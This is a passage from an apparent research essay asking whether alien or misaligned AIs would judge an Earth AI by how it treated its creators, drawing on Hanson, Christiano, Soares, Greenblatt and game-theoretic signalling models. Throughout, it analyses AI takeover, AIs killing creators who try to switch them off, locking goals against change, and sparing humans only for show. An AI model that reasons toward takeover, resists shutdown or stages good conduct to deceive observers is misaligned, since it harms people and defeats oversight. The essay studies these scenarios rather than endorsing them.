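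Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models the strongest version of this process, in which colonists hop between "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at one oasis, launches "seeds" towards others, and loses many of them on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. Let *G* be the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found at distance *x* after time *T*. Colonists at the leading edge end up with the strategy that maximizes the speed *x* ÷ *T* while keeping *G* at least 1.

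If *G* were greater than 1 at the edge, some colonists could trade their surplus offspring for speed, for instance by launching earlier with fewer seeds, and pull ahead of the rest. The process stops only when each colony founds one successor on average. By then, colonies have given up every other use of their resources for speed, and the colonists who remain in front value whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves a few saplings standing. He suggests that Earth could be one of those saplings, in a region that the colonists crossed long ago.

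That picture weakens the reputational argument. The few colonists left behind the front would be hurrying to catch up with it, so an AI on Earth might have nobody nearby to impress, however much space the wave had crossed. The agents at the front would have no time for questions about anyone's creators.

Hanson explicitly assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process runs long enough without interference from a rival wave. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he adds that the mix of personalities among humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial stage. A civilization in which a single AI controls all the probes has about as little uncoordinated competition as possible.

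### Why the selection may be weak

Buhler replies with what he calls the convergent preemptive colonization argument. Agents with many different goals can see that they will get more of what they want if they claim space first and use it later. They therefore expand as fast as pure expansionists do, so the race to claim space doesn't select for either group.

His main example comes from Carl Shulman, who imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people living rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can send the same kind of probe with a few extra instructions about what to do once the race is over. These instructions take up almost no room compared with the navigation data and engineering knowledge that any such probe must carry. If they slow the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians will be a hundredth of a light-year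 behind when the Locusts have travelled ten billion light-years.

In an infinite, static universe, even that tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround everyone else. But cosmic expansion limits how far any civilization can travel. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, even at the speed of light, so the handicap never has time to grow.

Sandberg's study also weakens the frontier argument by allowing longer jumps. Hanson's colonists take short steps, so the front passes through many generations. If probes can cross directly from one galaxy to another, there are few generations and little opportunity for evolution. A reader of Buhler's thesis argued that if a good enough engine lets even a slightly expansionist civilization travel at almost the speed of light, an extremely expansionist one can hardly go faster. Sandberg thinks that once competing probes reach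 their physical speed limit, luck determines the outcome.

Values may also stop changing before the race begins. An AI can store its goals digitally, compare copies and correct errors, so it is much better protected against mutation than living things are. If it fixes its goals early, only selection between civilizations remains. A misaligned AI has a clear motive to do this, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goals if they changed later. In civilizations that keep control of their AIs, values may be more likely to drift if members go on competing and changing their minds. Competition at the frontier could then reduce the kindness of aligned civilizations more than it worsens misaligned AIs.

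Another reader guessed that selection between civilizations is "extremely weak" and selection within them fairly weak. To this reader, the people now trying to control advanced AI seemed more grabby than average, but not drastically so, and strong selection would need many different agents to compete over a long period. Buhler answered that the main competition may not have started. If AIs remain under their makers' control and help several groups expand, groups that care only about expansion may expand faster than groups that insist on doing so safely. Both could be right about different cases, but the reader's view fits misaligned AIs better, because an AI that seizes power alone ends the competition on its planet.

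The postponement reply is incomplete, however, because an agent can put off building what it wants but can't always put off avoiding what it dislikes. One of Buhler's readers imagines that the most advanced technology requires an intermediate stage in which computer programs suffer. A civilization that refuses to cause this suffering would fall behind one that accepts it. Selection would then act against moral limits on how to expand, even if it didn't affect goals for the distant future.

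### Scattered values or similar ones

Which values become common depends on how well they spread and on the range of values that civilizations start with. In a comment on Buhler's thesis, Will Aldred describes several influences that narrow this range. Natural selection favours values that help organisms reproduce. Cultural evolution then changes these values in ways that are harder to predict, and species inclined to destroy themselves die out. As a result, a civilization's values are far from random by the time it can travel between stars.

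Aldred thinks that misaligned AI probably undoes some of this. If an AI's goals don't come from its makers, they needn't reflect how its makers evolved, and the goals of misaligned AIs as a group may be closer to a random sample of all possible goals. How close depends on whether alignment usually fails by a little or by a lot, because an AI that narrowly misses its makers' values still has most of the values that evolution gave them.

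If failed alignment usually leaves an AI with goals far from the intended ones, two misaligned AIs might have no more in common with each other than either has with its creators. An AI from Earth couldn't assume that the others shared its outlook just because they also escaped control. Selection for expansion would then remove AIs whose goals gave them no reason to leave home. The remaining AIs could still have very different opinions about creators, although most random goals would involve no opinion at all.

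An opposing argument is that the minds behind the largest civilizations will be more alike than people tend to assume. Such a civilization has won a long series of winner-take-most contests. Life based on carbon and water may arise so much earlier and more often than life based on other chemistry that it claims most of the universe. On each planet, the first species that can accumulate culture prevents others from doing the same. The societies that pull ahead of their neighbours are probably rich and technically advanced, and a small group within them builds the first superintelligence. Members of that group are likely to be clever, ambitious and good at working together.

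Social life may lead different species to develop similar behaviour. Helping relatives, returning favours and protecting one's reputation solve problems that any cooperating creatures would face. If these pressures are strong, most builders of superintelligence would understand what it means to owe someone for their help.

Each step in this argument is speculative, and the evidence for most of them comes from the history of one planet. The argument is also about the builders, and misalignment breaks the connection between their values and the AI's, so it applies mainly to successors that are aligned or nearly aligned. It could still matter for badly misaligned AIs, because similar people training AIs under similar competitive pressure may make similar mistakes, and the resulting AIs could resemble one another without resembling any of their creators.

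In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler argues that such reasoning can narrow down the values of expansionist aliens, and says that as far as he knows nobody is working on it. One reader replied that the question has little practical importance, because any superintelligence from Earth will be better than people at working out what aliens want. Under the reputational argument, whether the AI spares anyone therefore depends on its own estimate, which could differ greatly from people's best guess today.

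### Ruthlessness or only ambition

To spread across millions of galaxies, an AI must have a use for more resources than its home star can provide, or at least see distant territory as insurance. It must also plan over very long periods and keep its probes loyal. Selection between civilizations favours these traits, because an AI that is content to stay at home never becomes another civilization's neighbour, whether it is gentle or kills its creators.

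Killing its creators does very little to help an AI expand. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²², so an AI that leaves its creators one planetary system gives up only about one in 10²² of the stars it could own. If caring for them also delays its first probes by a century, it loses about 0.00003 percent of the volume it would have reached in a billion years. Differences in engines, luck and date of origin would hide an effect that small.

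Ruthlessness might help more before the expansion starts. An AI that hesitates to harm people may lose its chance to take over, or may lose control again afterwards, so the AIs that succeed could be more ruthless than AIs that attempt a takeover generally are. This applies only while the creators are still dangerous. Once an AI is far stronger than its creators, it would gain only the matter in their bodies and their planet by killing them.

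War between civilizations could also favour ruthlessness, if Sandberg is wrong and conquest benefits the conqueror. But it would favour civilizations willing to use force against rivals when they gain from it, and an AI could be like that and still leave a harmless species alone.

Selection does work against some principles we might hope to find among the observers. A civilization that refuses to settle any system containing life, or that seeks consent before every move, loses territory or time at each step of its expansion, and these losses add up. The most scrupulous civilizations may therefore hold less territory than their numbers would suggest. But disapproving of an AI that exterminated its makers doesn't slow expansion. An observer can expand at full speed for a billion years and ask what happened to a newcomer's creators only when the two meet.

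## Whether misaligned AIs would care how another AI treated its creators

If misaligned AIs hold most of the universe, an AI from Earth will probably meet one that killed its own makers or pushed them aside. That AI may study the newcomer's past to predict its behavior, but the objection assumes that it would not otherwise care whether the newcomer had killed humanity.

### What the word "misaligned" leaves open

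Misalignment is a relation between an AI and its own creators, so it doesn't settle what the AI would think of another AI's treatment of another species. A man who has fallen out with his parents may still be appalled by a neighbour who murdered hers. To show that misaligned AIs would be indifferent, the objector needs a theory of how AIs acquire goals when their creators fail to choose them.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument from human evolution. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, and many of them are kind anyway. So even if AI developers cannot instil kindness on purpose, their AIs might still have some.

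In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked whether an unaligned AI could have values that people would be glad to see prevail. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that he separates this from the question of whether an AI can suffer, since an AI that deserves sympathy may feel none for others. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. One candidate is a civilization that evolves inside a computer simulation and then takes over the real world. Nobody would have aligned its members with human wishes, but they would have evolved much as humans did. Christiano guessed that the good done by unaligned AIs would make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment. He added that more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 percent.

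The essay also partly supports the objection. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to humanity's children, as optimists tend to do, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. An alien AI of that sort would hardly mourn humanity. Christiano also judges whether an AI is a good successor by what it would do with distant galaxies, and an AI could fill those galaxies with wonderful lives while taking no interest in how a neighbouring AI came to power.

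### Goals that have nothing to do with living things

A paperclip maximizer would care how another AI treated its creators only for what this showed about that AI's future behaviour, because the treatment itself wouldn't change the number of paperclips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer has too much influence. People often assume that an AI will have alien or "random" preferences unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to align it, and they may be picturing the maximizer when they do.

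Nate Soares defends a more careful version of the assumption in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). People have narrow desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and broad ones, such as the wish that aliens get whatever they want and enjoy it. Soares shares the broad desires, and would count a future full of strange minds having strange fun as a success. But he thinks these desires are as human as the taste for ice cream, and no more persuasive to a mind that lacks them. A queen ant, for example, wouldn't start wishing people well just because they wished her well.

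An AI can have goals more complex than making paperclips and still be indifferent to how creators are treated. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers AIs that care only about the final arrangement of matter. They have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first, and would kill aliens for their planet even if leaving them alone used only a tiny share of their resources. Such an AI couldn't object in principle to a past killing either, because it wouldn't care how the matter became available. The final arrangement might include living creatures, but the AI would choose which ones.

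### Distorted versions of the creators' values

If alignment fails narrowly, an AI may end up with warped copies of its makers' values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to go badly. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might have people repeat the same "best" day forever. One that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences, much as conservationists might remove agonizing parasites from nature if they could. One that counted nearly all life forms as people might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. These are illustrations, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI simply kills everyone. They argue that people will flourish only if an AI cares about them in exactly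 the right way, and that this is a small target.

A much wider range of values would lead an AI to object to another AI killing its creators than would lead it to treat its own creators well. An observer can dislike the extermination of humans without knowing how to make them happy. An AI that wants to edit people, or to grant them foolish wishes, loses something if no people are left. Many AIs whose values are slightly wrong, but wrong enough to ruin their own creators, would therefore still think worse of a newcomer that had killed everyone. This gives the newcomer a reason to keep humans alive, though perhaps in the condition the observer likes rather than the one humans would choose.

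The bigger difficulty for the reputational argument is that such leftover values might cover only an AI's own makers. Greenblatt notes that humans are highly salient in the training of AIs on Earth, so an AI might acquire preferences about humans in particular. An alien AI might likewise care only about its makers. Whether it minded what happened on Earth would depend on whether it cared about them specifically or as members of a wider group, such as beings that can be hurt. Greenblatt suspects that an AI that thought the matter over would endorse something less specific than a fixation on the individuals alive during its training. That would help humans if the AI widened its concern, but the AI might drop that concern instead.

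An observer that cares about other creatures, even nematodes, could also judge a new AI badly despite its sparing its creators. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little motivation to save people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, killing other creatures.

### A small weight on leaving weaker beings alone

In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano accepted that nothing guarantees cosmopolitan values, but disputed the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. By "kindness" he means respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. This definition covers strangers as well as creators, so his argument applies directly to alien observers.

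Christiano estimates that humans would together spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weak agents. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it striking that they were so confident of a millionfold difference from the only intelligent species anyone has observed. One species is weak evidence, but Christiano thinks it is better evidence than speculation about which minds are typical.

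He also argues that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. An AI with a single goal has one chance to be kind, whereas an AI whose preferences consist of many loosely related fragments has many chances. If there are *N* independent fragments and each is kind with probability *p*, the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If there were a trillion fragments, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63 percent. (The numbers are only illustrative.) If the fragments were all kind or all unkind together, the chance would be one in a trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI's preferences would have independent effects, because each is likely to distort the others. If so, an AI could have a kind fragment and still do nothing its beneficiaries would recognize as kind.

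Christiano asked whether Soares thought kindness was rare among aliens or only among AIs. The answer determines which observers might sympathize with the creators of an AI from Earth. If evolved aliens are often kind and AIs never are, the sympathetic observers are the aliens and the AIs aligned with them. If kindness is rare among both, even AIs aligned with their creators will mostly be indifferent. If it is common among both, the objector can't infer indifference from misalignment.

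Christiano understood Yudkowsky to believe that perhaps 5 percent of alien species would be kind, but that almost no AIs produced by machine learning would be. The reasoning was that human kindness depends on a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, weren't smart enough to track exactly who owed what, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict one another.

Christiano thinks this list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten accidents each made humans a little kinder, other species have presumably had accidents of their own. The total of ten independent influences of similar size also varies about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single influence, so humans are less likely to be a freak case. He finds comparable influences on AIs. Their developers train them in settings that reward kindness to people, have them imitate people who are known to be kind,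 and expect them at least to appear kind. One reader was persuaded to raise their estimate of aliens' kindness but still expected AIs to lack it.

Some of these influences may not exist elsewhere. Imitation makes an AI kind only if its makers were kind, and rewarding an AI for being nice to its trainers wouldn't necessarily make it care about a species in another galaxy. Christiano's argument from messy preferences applies more widely because it doesn't depend on what the makers were like.

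The counterargument Christiano took most seriously is that evolution shaped humans while they were not very intelligent. If it had kept shaping them as they became smarter, it might have removed their kindness wherever kindness gave them no advantage. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano replied that this would remove kindness only if kindness made the AIs worse at the training tasks, though he agreed that enough training of that sort would eventually remove it.

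Soares mostly disputed what a small preference for kindness would amount to. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if they met a young alien civilization, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. An AI might likewise spend its millionth of resources on something close to respecting the weak that it preferred. Christiano answered that ordinary people who wanted to help a creature would ask what it wanted, and would try something else if it hated the help. Soares shifted slightly towards expecting a random unfriendly AI to keep people around and warp them rather than kill them. He allowed that the argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand.

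### From slight caring to action

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt puts the chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85 percent. He puts the chance that it would be willing to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to this at perhaps 30 percent. These figures don't measure how likely an AI is to care about humans for their own sake, because they include cases in which someone else compensates the AI for sparing people. Still, a small motivation may be enough, since Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month.

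A critic objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 will buy only peaches, rather than an apple once in every hundred purchases. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up that small share.

Both descriptions fit some possible AI. Suppose an AI spends a share *x* of its resources on its main projects and the remaining share *y* on weaker beings, and gives the second use a tiny weight *w*. If it maximizes (1 − *w*)*x* + *wy*, every unit is worth more to it when spent on its projects, so it sets *y* to zero. If each further unit matters less than the one before, so that it maximizes (1 − *w*) log *x* + *w* log *y*, the best choice is *y* = *w*. An AI with 10²² stars and a weight of one billionth would then devote ten trillion stars to weaker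 beings. The critic thought that valuing each further unit less was a human habit and would be odd in a superintelligence.

A peach-buying observer might still prefer a newcomer that had spared its creators, but only when choosing between two newcomers that were otherwise almost equally useful to it.

Kindness might also disappear as an AI thought harder about what it wanted. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the exchange took place, compared this to the loss of religious belief. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that people in the future would do nothing for the gods. Those people would have stopped believing that "gods" referred to anything real, rather than become callous. Habryka expects a superintelligence to find ideas such as "weak agent" and "preference" similarly confused. He thinks he might himself end up giving no special consideration to beings who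 merely happened to be alive in 2022. An observer that reached this view would see little wrong with replacing a species with something better.

Another participant answered that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards a result it could recognize as kind. Habryka replied that a mind's reflection seldom seems horrifying to the mind doing it, even when the outcome horrifies everyone else. This seems right, but it doesn't establish whether reflection would make an AI more or less kind. Greenblatt finds it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, want to end the lives of people who wished to go on living, and nobody has shown that AIs would be more likely than humans to want this.

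How the observer treated its own creators is better evidence than any of this. Suppose that half of all misaligned AIs care slightly about weaker beings, and that 30 percent of these still kill their creators because it looks like the surest way to take over. Suppose also that all the AIs that don't care kill theirs. Then only 23 percent of the AIs that killed their creators care slightly about weaker beings. An AI from Earth that met a neighbour with no surviving creators should therefore expect less sympathy from it than from misaligned AIs in general.

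### Humans as honey bees

Even a kind observer might not count humans among the beings whose treatment matters. A superintelligence might see humans the way people have seen honey bees for most of history, as useful in some ways but strategically irrelevant. Few people choose trading partners by how they treat their bees, and a superintelligence might likewise not choose them by how they treated their creators.

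Governments occasionally object to how other countries treat animals. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling, and the abuse of exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses became an issue between Australia and Indonesia. In both cases the relationship between the countries depended mainly on other things. These disputes show that outsiders can care about much weaker creatures, but that their concern rarely decides whom they deal with. Whales also attract far more concern than bees do, and an AI from Earth could hardly know whether an alien machine would see humans as more like whales or more like bees.

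An AI that killed its own creators could in principle disapprove when another AI did the same, just as people who object to cruelty abroad often eat meat. But human hypocrisy comes in large part from wanting to look decent to others, and an AI that has ruled alone for a million years may have lost that desire or never had it.

The comparison is incomplete because bees didn't build people. An observer that has thought about its own origins may see creators as different from other weak beings. That could make it more sympathetic to them, or less so if it mainly remembers its own makers trying to switch it off.

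### Living humans and past killings

Once humans are dead, an observer that wanted them to live behaves differently from one that condemns their killer. An observer that only wants weaker beings to do well would have no humans left to protect, and punishing the AI that killed them would use up resources that could help someone else. If humans were still alive, the same observer might offer the AI a reward for keeping them well. This could still be a strong incentive, because losing the reward by killing its creators would be as bad for the AI as a penalty of the same size.

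But an observer that cares only about the future may accept a substitute for living creators. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Yudkowsky says that he sometimes mentions the possibility of an AI storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later. An AI could kill everyone, keep scans of their brains, and still have something to offer such a buyer, though this would not satisfy an observer that condemned the killing itself.

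Caring about how creatures live doesn't always mean wanting them to exist. One reader, who told Christiano that he overrated human kindness, loathed factory farming and would have given up a large part of their own resources to end it. The same reader wished chickens well but was untroubled by a future without any. An observer with this attitude to humans would object to an AI that kept them in misery, but might not object to one that had let them die out painlessly. Such an observer would be worse than an indifferent one for an AI that meant to keep its creators alive using as few resources as possible.

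An AI's goals must meet more conditions for it to condemn another agent than for it to be kind. They must concern what agents do, not only how things turn out. They must also cover other agents' behavior, since an AI could always obey a rule against killing without wanting to enforce it on anyone else. And they must still apply after the victims are gone. Humans have goals that meet all three conditions, perhaps because their ancestors lived in groups where a wrongdoer who went unpunished was likely to do more harm. A misaligned AI might inherit this attitude from makers with a similar past, but there is less reason to expect it than to expect a slight preference for leaving weaker beings alone.

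However, an observer can hold a newcomer's past conduct against it without caring about the victims. An alien AI that didn't care about humans could still honour the reciprocal bargain proposed in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, but only for instrumental reasons.

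## What an indifferent observer could infer from the creators' fate

An alien AI with no sympathy for creators still needs to know whether a newcomer from Earth is reliable, meaning that it keeps agreements and doesn't attack a neighbour whenever an attack would benefit it. The observer can't see reliability directly, but it could infer something about it from what the newcomer did to the species that built it.

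Human governments make similar inferences from one another's conduct at home. Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and let more persecuted Soviet Jews emigrate. Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more, although neither act reduced the number of Soviet missiles.

### When sparing creators counts as evidence

Sparing its creators is evidence that an AI is reliable only if reliable AIs spare their creators more often than unreliable ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the observer's initial probability that the newcomer is reliable, *s* the share of reliable AIs that spare their creators, and *u* the share of unreliable AIs that do. If the newcomer spared its creators, the new probability is

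*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

An observer might start with a 0.5 probability that a newcomer AI is reliable, and believe that 30 percent of reliable AIs spare their creators, compared with 10 percent of unreliable ones. Learning that the newcomer spared its creators would raise that probability to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05), or 0.75, while learning that it killed them would lower it to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44.

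Killing has the smaller effect because 80 percent of AIs in this example do it, and an observer learns little from something it expected. Even if only 3 percent of reliable AIs and 1 percent of unreliable ones spared their creators, the observer's estimated probability that a newcomer is reliable would rise to 0.75 if it spared them and stay just below 0.5 if it killed them. An observer in a universe full of AIs that killed their creators might therefore think little worse of another that did so, while still noticing any that spared them.

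Killing creators may not be that common. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that human extinction is only about 25 percent likely after an AI takeover, though he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. If the same held elsewhere, reliable AIs might spare their creators 90 percent of the time and unreliable ones 60 percent. Sparing them would then raise the estimated chance that the AI is reliable only from 0.5 to 0.6, while killing them would lower it to 0.2, so the AI would have less to gain from a good record and more to lose from a bad one.

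A change in the observer's estimate matters to the AI only if it changes what the observer does. Suppose the observer would gain two units from dealing with a reliable partner and lose three from dealing with an unreliable one. It should then accept the deal if the chance that the partner is reliable is above 0.6. With the original sparing rates, it would deal with the AI that spared its creators and refuse the one that killed them. It would deal with both if it stood to lose only one unit, and with neither if it stood to lose ten.

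The creators' fate provides no evidence if the two sparing rates are equal. If both are 20 percent, the estimate stays at 0.5 whether or not the newcomer spared its creators. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have such a case in mind. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI that took humanity's property would no more look like a thief to other AIs than a man does when he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Honest farmers take eggs as readily as dishonest ones, so a visitor can't judge a farmer's honesty from an empty nest.

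Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), thinks AIs would remain committed to human property rights even if humans did no useful work, because expropriating humans might disrupt capital markets in general. An AI would have this reason for restraint only if it planned to keep trading in those markets. The argument also requires many AIs with holdings in one economy. An AI that has taken over Earth by itself has no such market to protect, and an alien in another galaxy has no investments on Earth.

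### What the act could reveal

The creators' fate is the best precedent for an observer that expects to be much weaker than the newcomer, because the observer would also face something that can take whatever it wants. An observer of equal strength can rely on deterrence, since an AI that kills the helpless may still respect a neighbour that could hurt it.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people ignored the property rights of dodos and, until fairly recently, of people from other cultures. The second case should worry an observer, because those people could make and keep agreements. Even if the newcomer treats its equals well, it may not regard the observer as an equal.

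This supports the reputational argument less than it might seem to, because the observers that most need the record are the weakest, and they have the least to offer or threaten. The observers that matter most to an AI from Earth are those that are stronger now but fear it will overtake them, and those that can't tell which side is stronger. Powers that have developed separately over hundreds of millions of years could easily be unsure which of them is stronger.

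An AI's treatment of its creators is also informative because nobody on its planet can stop it. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, models a declining state that withdraws from a region and so stops constraining a rising one. A hostile rising state uses this opportunity to change the regional order, so cooperation is more convincing from a state that had the same opportunity. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour proves little until its creators can no longer switch it off. The comparison is weaker if the AI suspects that aliens are watching, because it then still has someone to fear.

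In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had 215 Oxford students divide £8 with a stranger, who had no say, by giving either £3.50 or £1. Each student then played a trust game with someone else. One player could hand over money, which the experimenters increased, and the other could return a fair share or keep nearly all of it.

Only 23 percent of the students had chosen the generous split, but 80 percent of those students returned the money, compared with 28 percent of the others. Since about 40 percent of all students returned it, learning that a student was generous doubled the chance that the student was trustworthy, while learning that a student was ungenerous lowered it by only 12 percentage points. The example where few AIs spare their creators shows the same asymmetry.

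Gambetta and Przepiorka think generosity and trustworthiness are linked because the dispositions behind them overlap. In machines, those dispositions may not overlap. An AI could keep every contract because it values the benefits of trade, yet have no inclination to share anything with those who can't trade.

Keeping promises may also have more to do with honesty than with kindness. In one version of the experiment, students could lie about how they had divided the money. Of the 18 who told the truth, 15 returned the money in the trust game, whereas 18 of the 23 liars kept it. An observer worried about broken agreements might therefore look at how the newcomer came to power. An AI that took over after years of promising always to obey its creators broke its word even if it then spared everyone, while an AI that never promised anything could kill its creators without breaking a promise.

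Greenblatt thinks that if humans died, it would probably be as a by-product of industrial expansion. Such deaths would show that the AI was indifferent and wanted resources, but not that it was treacherous. An observer could already have guessed that an expanding AI wants resources, so it would learn little from that. It may learn more about the AI's patience. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would have delayed the expansion by less than a month. If so, an AI that refused to wait could be a poor partner in agreements that take a million years to produce benefits. But it could also be patient and have expected that no observer would ever mind.

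The creators' survival can also mislead an observer. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, model costly help as a signal of the helper's stake in the recipient, which is how much the helper gains when the recipient does well. A stake is specific to one relationship. A parent's devotion to a child is poor evidence of how the parent treats customers, and an AI whose training attached it to humans may feel nothing for aliens. If attachment leads another 20 percent of both reliable and unreliable AIs to spare their creators, the rates in the original example become 50 and 30 percent, and sparing them raises the estimate only to about 0.63. To distinguish attachment from general restraint, an observer could check how the newcomer treated other weak creatures, such as the animals on its home planet.

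### Sparing creators for show

An AI that spares its creators only because someone may be watching is putting on a display, and an unreliable AI can do the same. In signalling theory, according to Barclay and colleagues, an honest signal must be worth sending for honest signallers but not for dishonest ones. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) derives a related condition, that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

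The payoffs in Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment show how this can fail. Choosing the generous split cost a student £2.50. Winning a partner's trust was worth £8 to someone who planned to keep all the money but only £4 to someone who planned to return a share, so cheaters had more to gain from appearing generous. Longer relationships can reverse this advantage. If an honest player could expect three such deals and a cheater only one, trust would be worth £12 to the honest player and still £8 to the cheater. Only the honest player would then gain by giving a gift that cost £10.

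Keeping one species alive takes so few resources that it wouldn't show whether an AI will cooperate with its neighbours or plans to betray them. The small sacrifice makes sparing the creators worthwhile for a selfish AI, but an AI planning betrayal could make it just as easily. Leaving the creators a large share of the galaxy would be more convincing, but fewer selfish AIs would think it worth giving up that much.

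An act that takes little sacrifice can still be informative if the agent didn't foresee its use as a signal. Gambetta and Przepiorka call such generosity natural, and most of their students divided the £8 without knowing that a trust game would follow. In the condition where students knew from the start, 11 percent were generous and then pocketed their partner's money, compared with 3 percent in the other conditions. A superintelligence will almost certainly consider how observers might interpret its actions, especially if it has read the letters that Turchin and others have written to it. By spreading the argument for sparing creators, these writers may make the act slightly less convincing as a signal.

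However, imitation doesn't remove the incentive to spare creators. If unreliable AIs learn to spare theirs for show, 99 percent of reliable AIs and 95 percent of unreliable ones might do so. Sparing its creators would then raise the observer's estimate of the probability that an AI is reliable only from 0.5 to 0.51, but killing them would lower it to about 0.17. The incentive disappears only if reliable and unreliable AIs kill their creators at the same rate. An AI that restrains itself for show has also demonstrated that it responds to incentives, which may be all a trading partner needs as long as the incentives last.

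### An observer that killed its own creators

An observer might have destroyed its own creators and kept every bargain since. Its history is compatible with the Bayesian argument, which doesn't require that every AI that kills its creators be treacherous. In the original example, 70 percent of reliable AIs kill their creators, so this observer is a typical reliable AI. It can still consistently judge a newcomer that killed its creators slightly less likely to be reliable than one that didn't, just as a reliable borrower who once missed a payment may prefer to lend to people who never have.

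An observer that killed its own creators also knows why it did so. If they were trying to switch it off, it may expect that most reliable AIs would have done the same, and so infer little from a similar killing by a newcomer. It would learn more if the newcomer had wiped out its creators long after they became harmless, because unreliable AIs may be more likely than reliable ones to kill for a small gain, even if both are equally likely to kill in self-defence. The timing of the killing may therefore be as informative as the killing itself.

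An observer that betrays its own partners may be more suspicious of newcomers. When Gambetta and Przepiorka's students knew nothing about a partner, only 19 percent of those who kept the money in their own turn trusted that partner, against 86 percent of those who returned a share. But the students who kept the money responded strongly to good evidence, and 63 percent of them trusted a partner who they knew had been generous without foreseeing the trust game. The figure fell to about 40 percent when the partner could have been lying or generous for show, although these differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

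If alien AIs are similar, the untrustworthy ones may find a newcomer's record most useful, because they won't trust anyone without one. They would also be the quickest to suspect that the record was staged. This affects how observers interpret the record even if none of them cares about the creators.

### Rules for judging conduct towards others

Observers may also belong to a community with shared rules about whom to trust. Biologists and economists study such rules as indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped others. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes two main versions. Under image scoring, a person gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal, whoever the other party was. Under standing rules, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing,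 but not by refusing to help someone in bad standing.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four simple rules. All of them approve of helping someone good and disapprove of refusing to. Counting sparing creators as help and killing them as an extreme form of refusal, the rules differ only over creators in bad standing:

| Rule | Newcomer spared bad creators | Newcomer killed bad creators |
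|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

An AI's reputation could therefore depend on what its creators had done. If they had tortured their machines or broken a treaty with the AI, an observer using a standing rule might consider the AI justified in killing them. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) reports simulations in which natural selection favoured the stern-judging rule. Under that rule, even mercy towards such creators would count against the AI.

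Standing rules are fairer than scoring but need more information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the other party's standing, which depends on that party's earlier dealings, and so on. Milinski thinks this is why people mostly use scoring. In one of his experiments, each group of students included a player secretly told never to help anyone. Those who refused to help this player had a good excuse, but the rest of the group penalized them almost as often as scoring predicts. An alien observer with a good record of events on Earth could use standing rules, and might excuse killings that a less informed observer would condemn.

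Rules that condemn their own followers tend not to last, which helps the objector. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others, across several kinds of social dilemma. Only 1,024 formed a cluster that was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In each of these, players in good standing cooperate with good partners and refuse to cooperate with bad ones, and observers give a good reputation to exactly those who follow the rule for acting.

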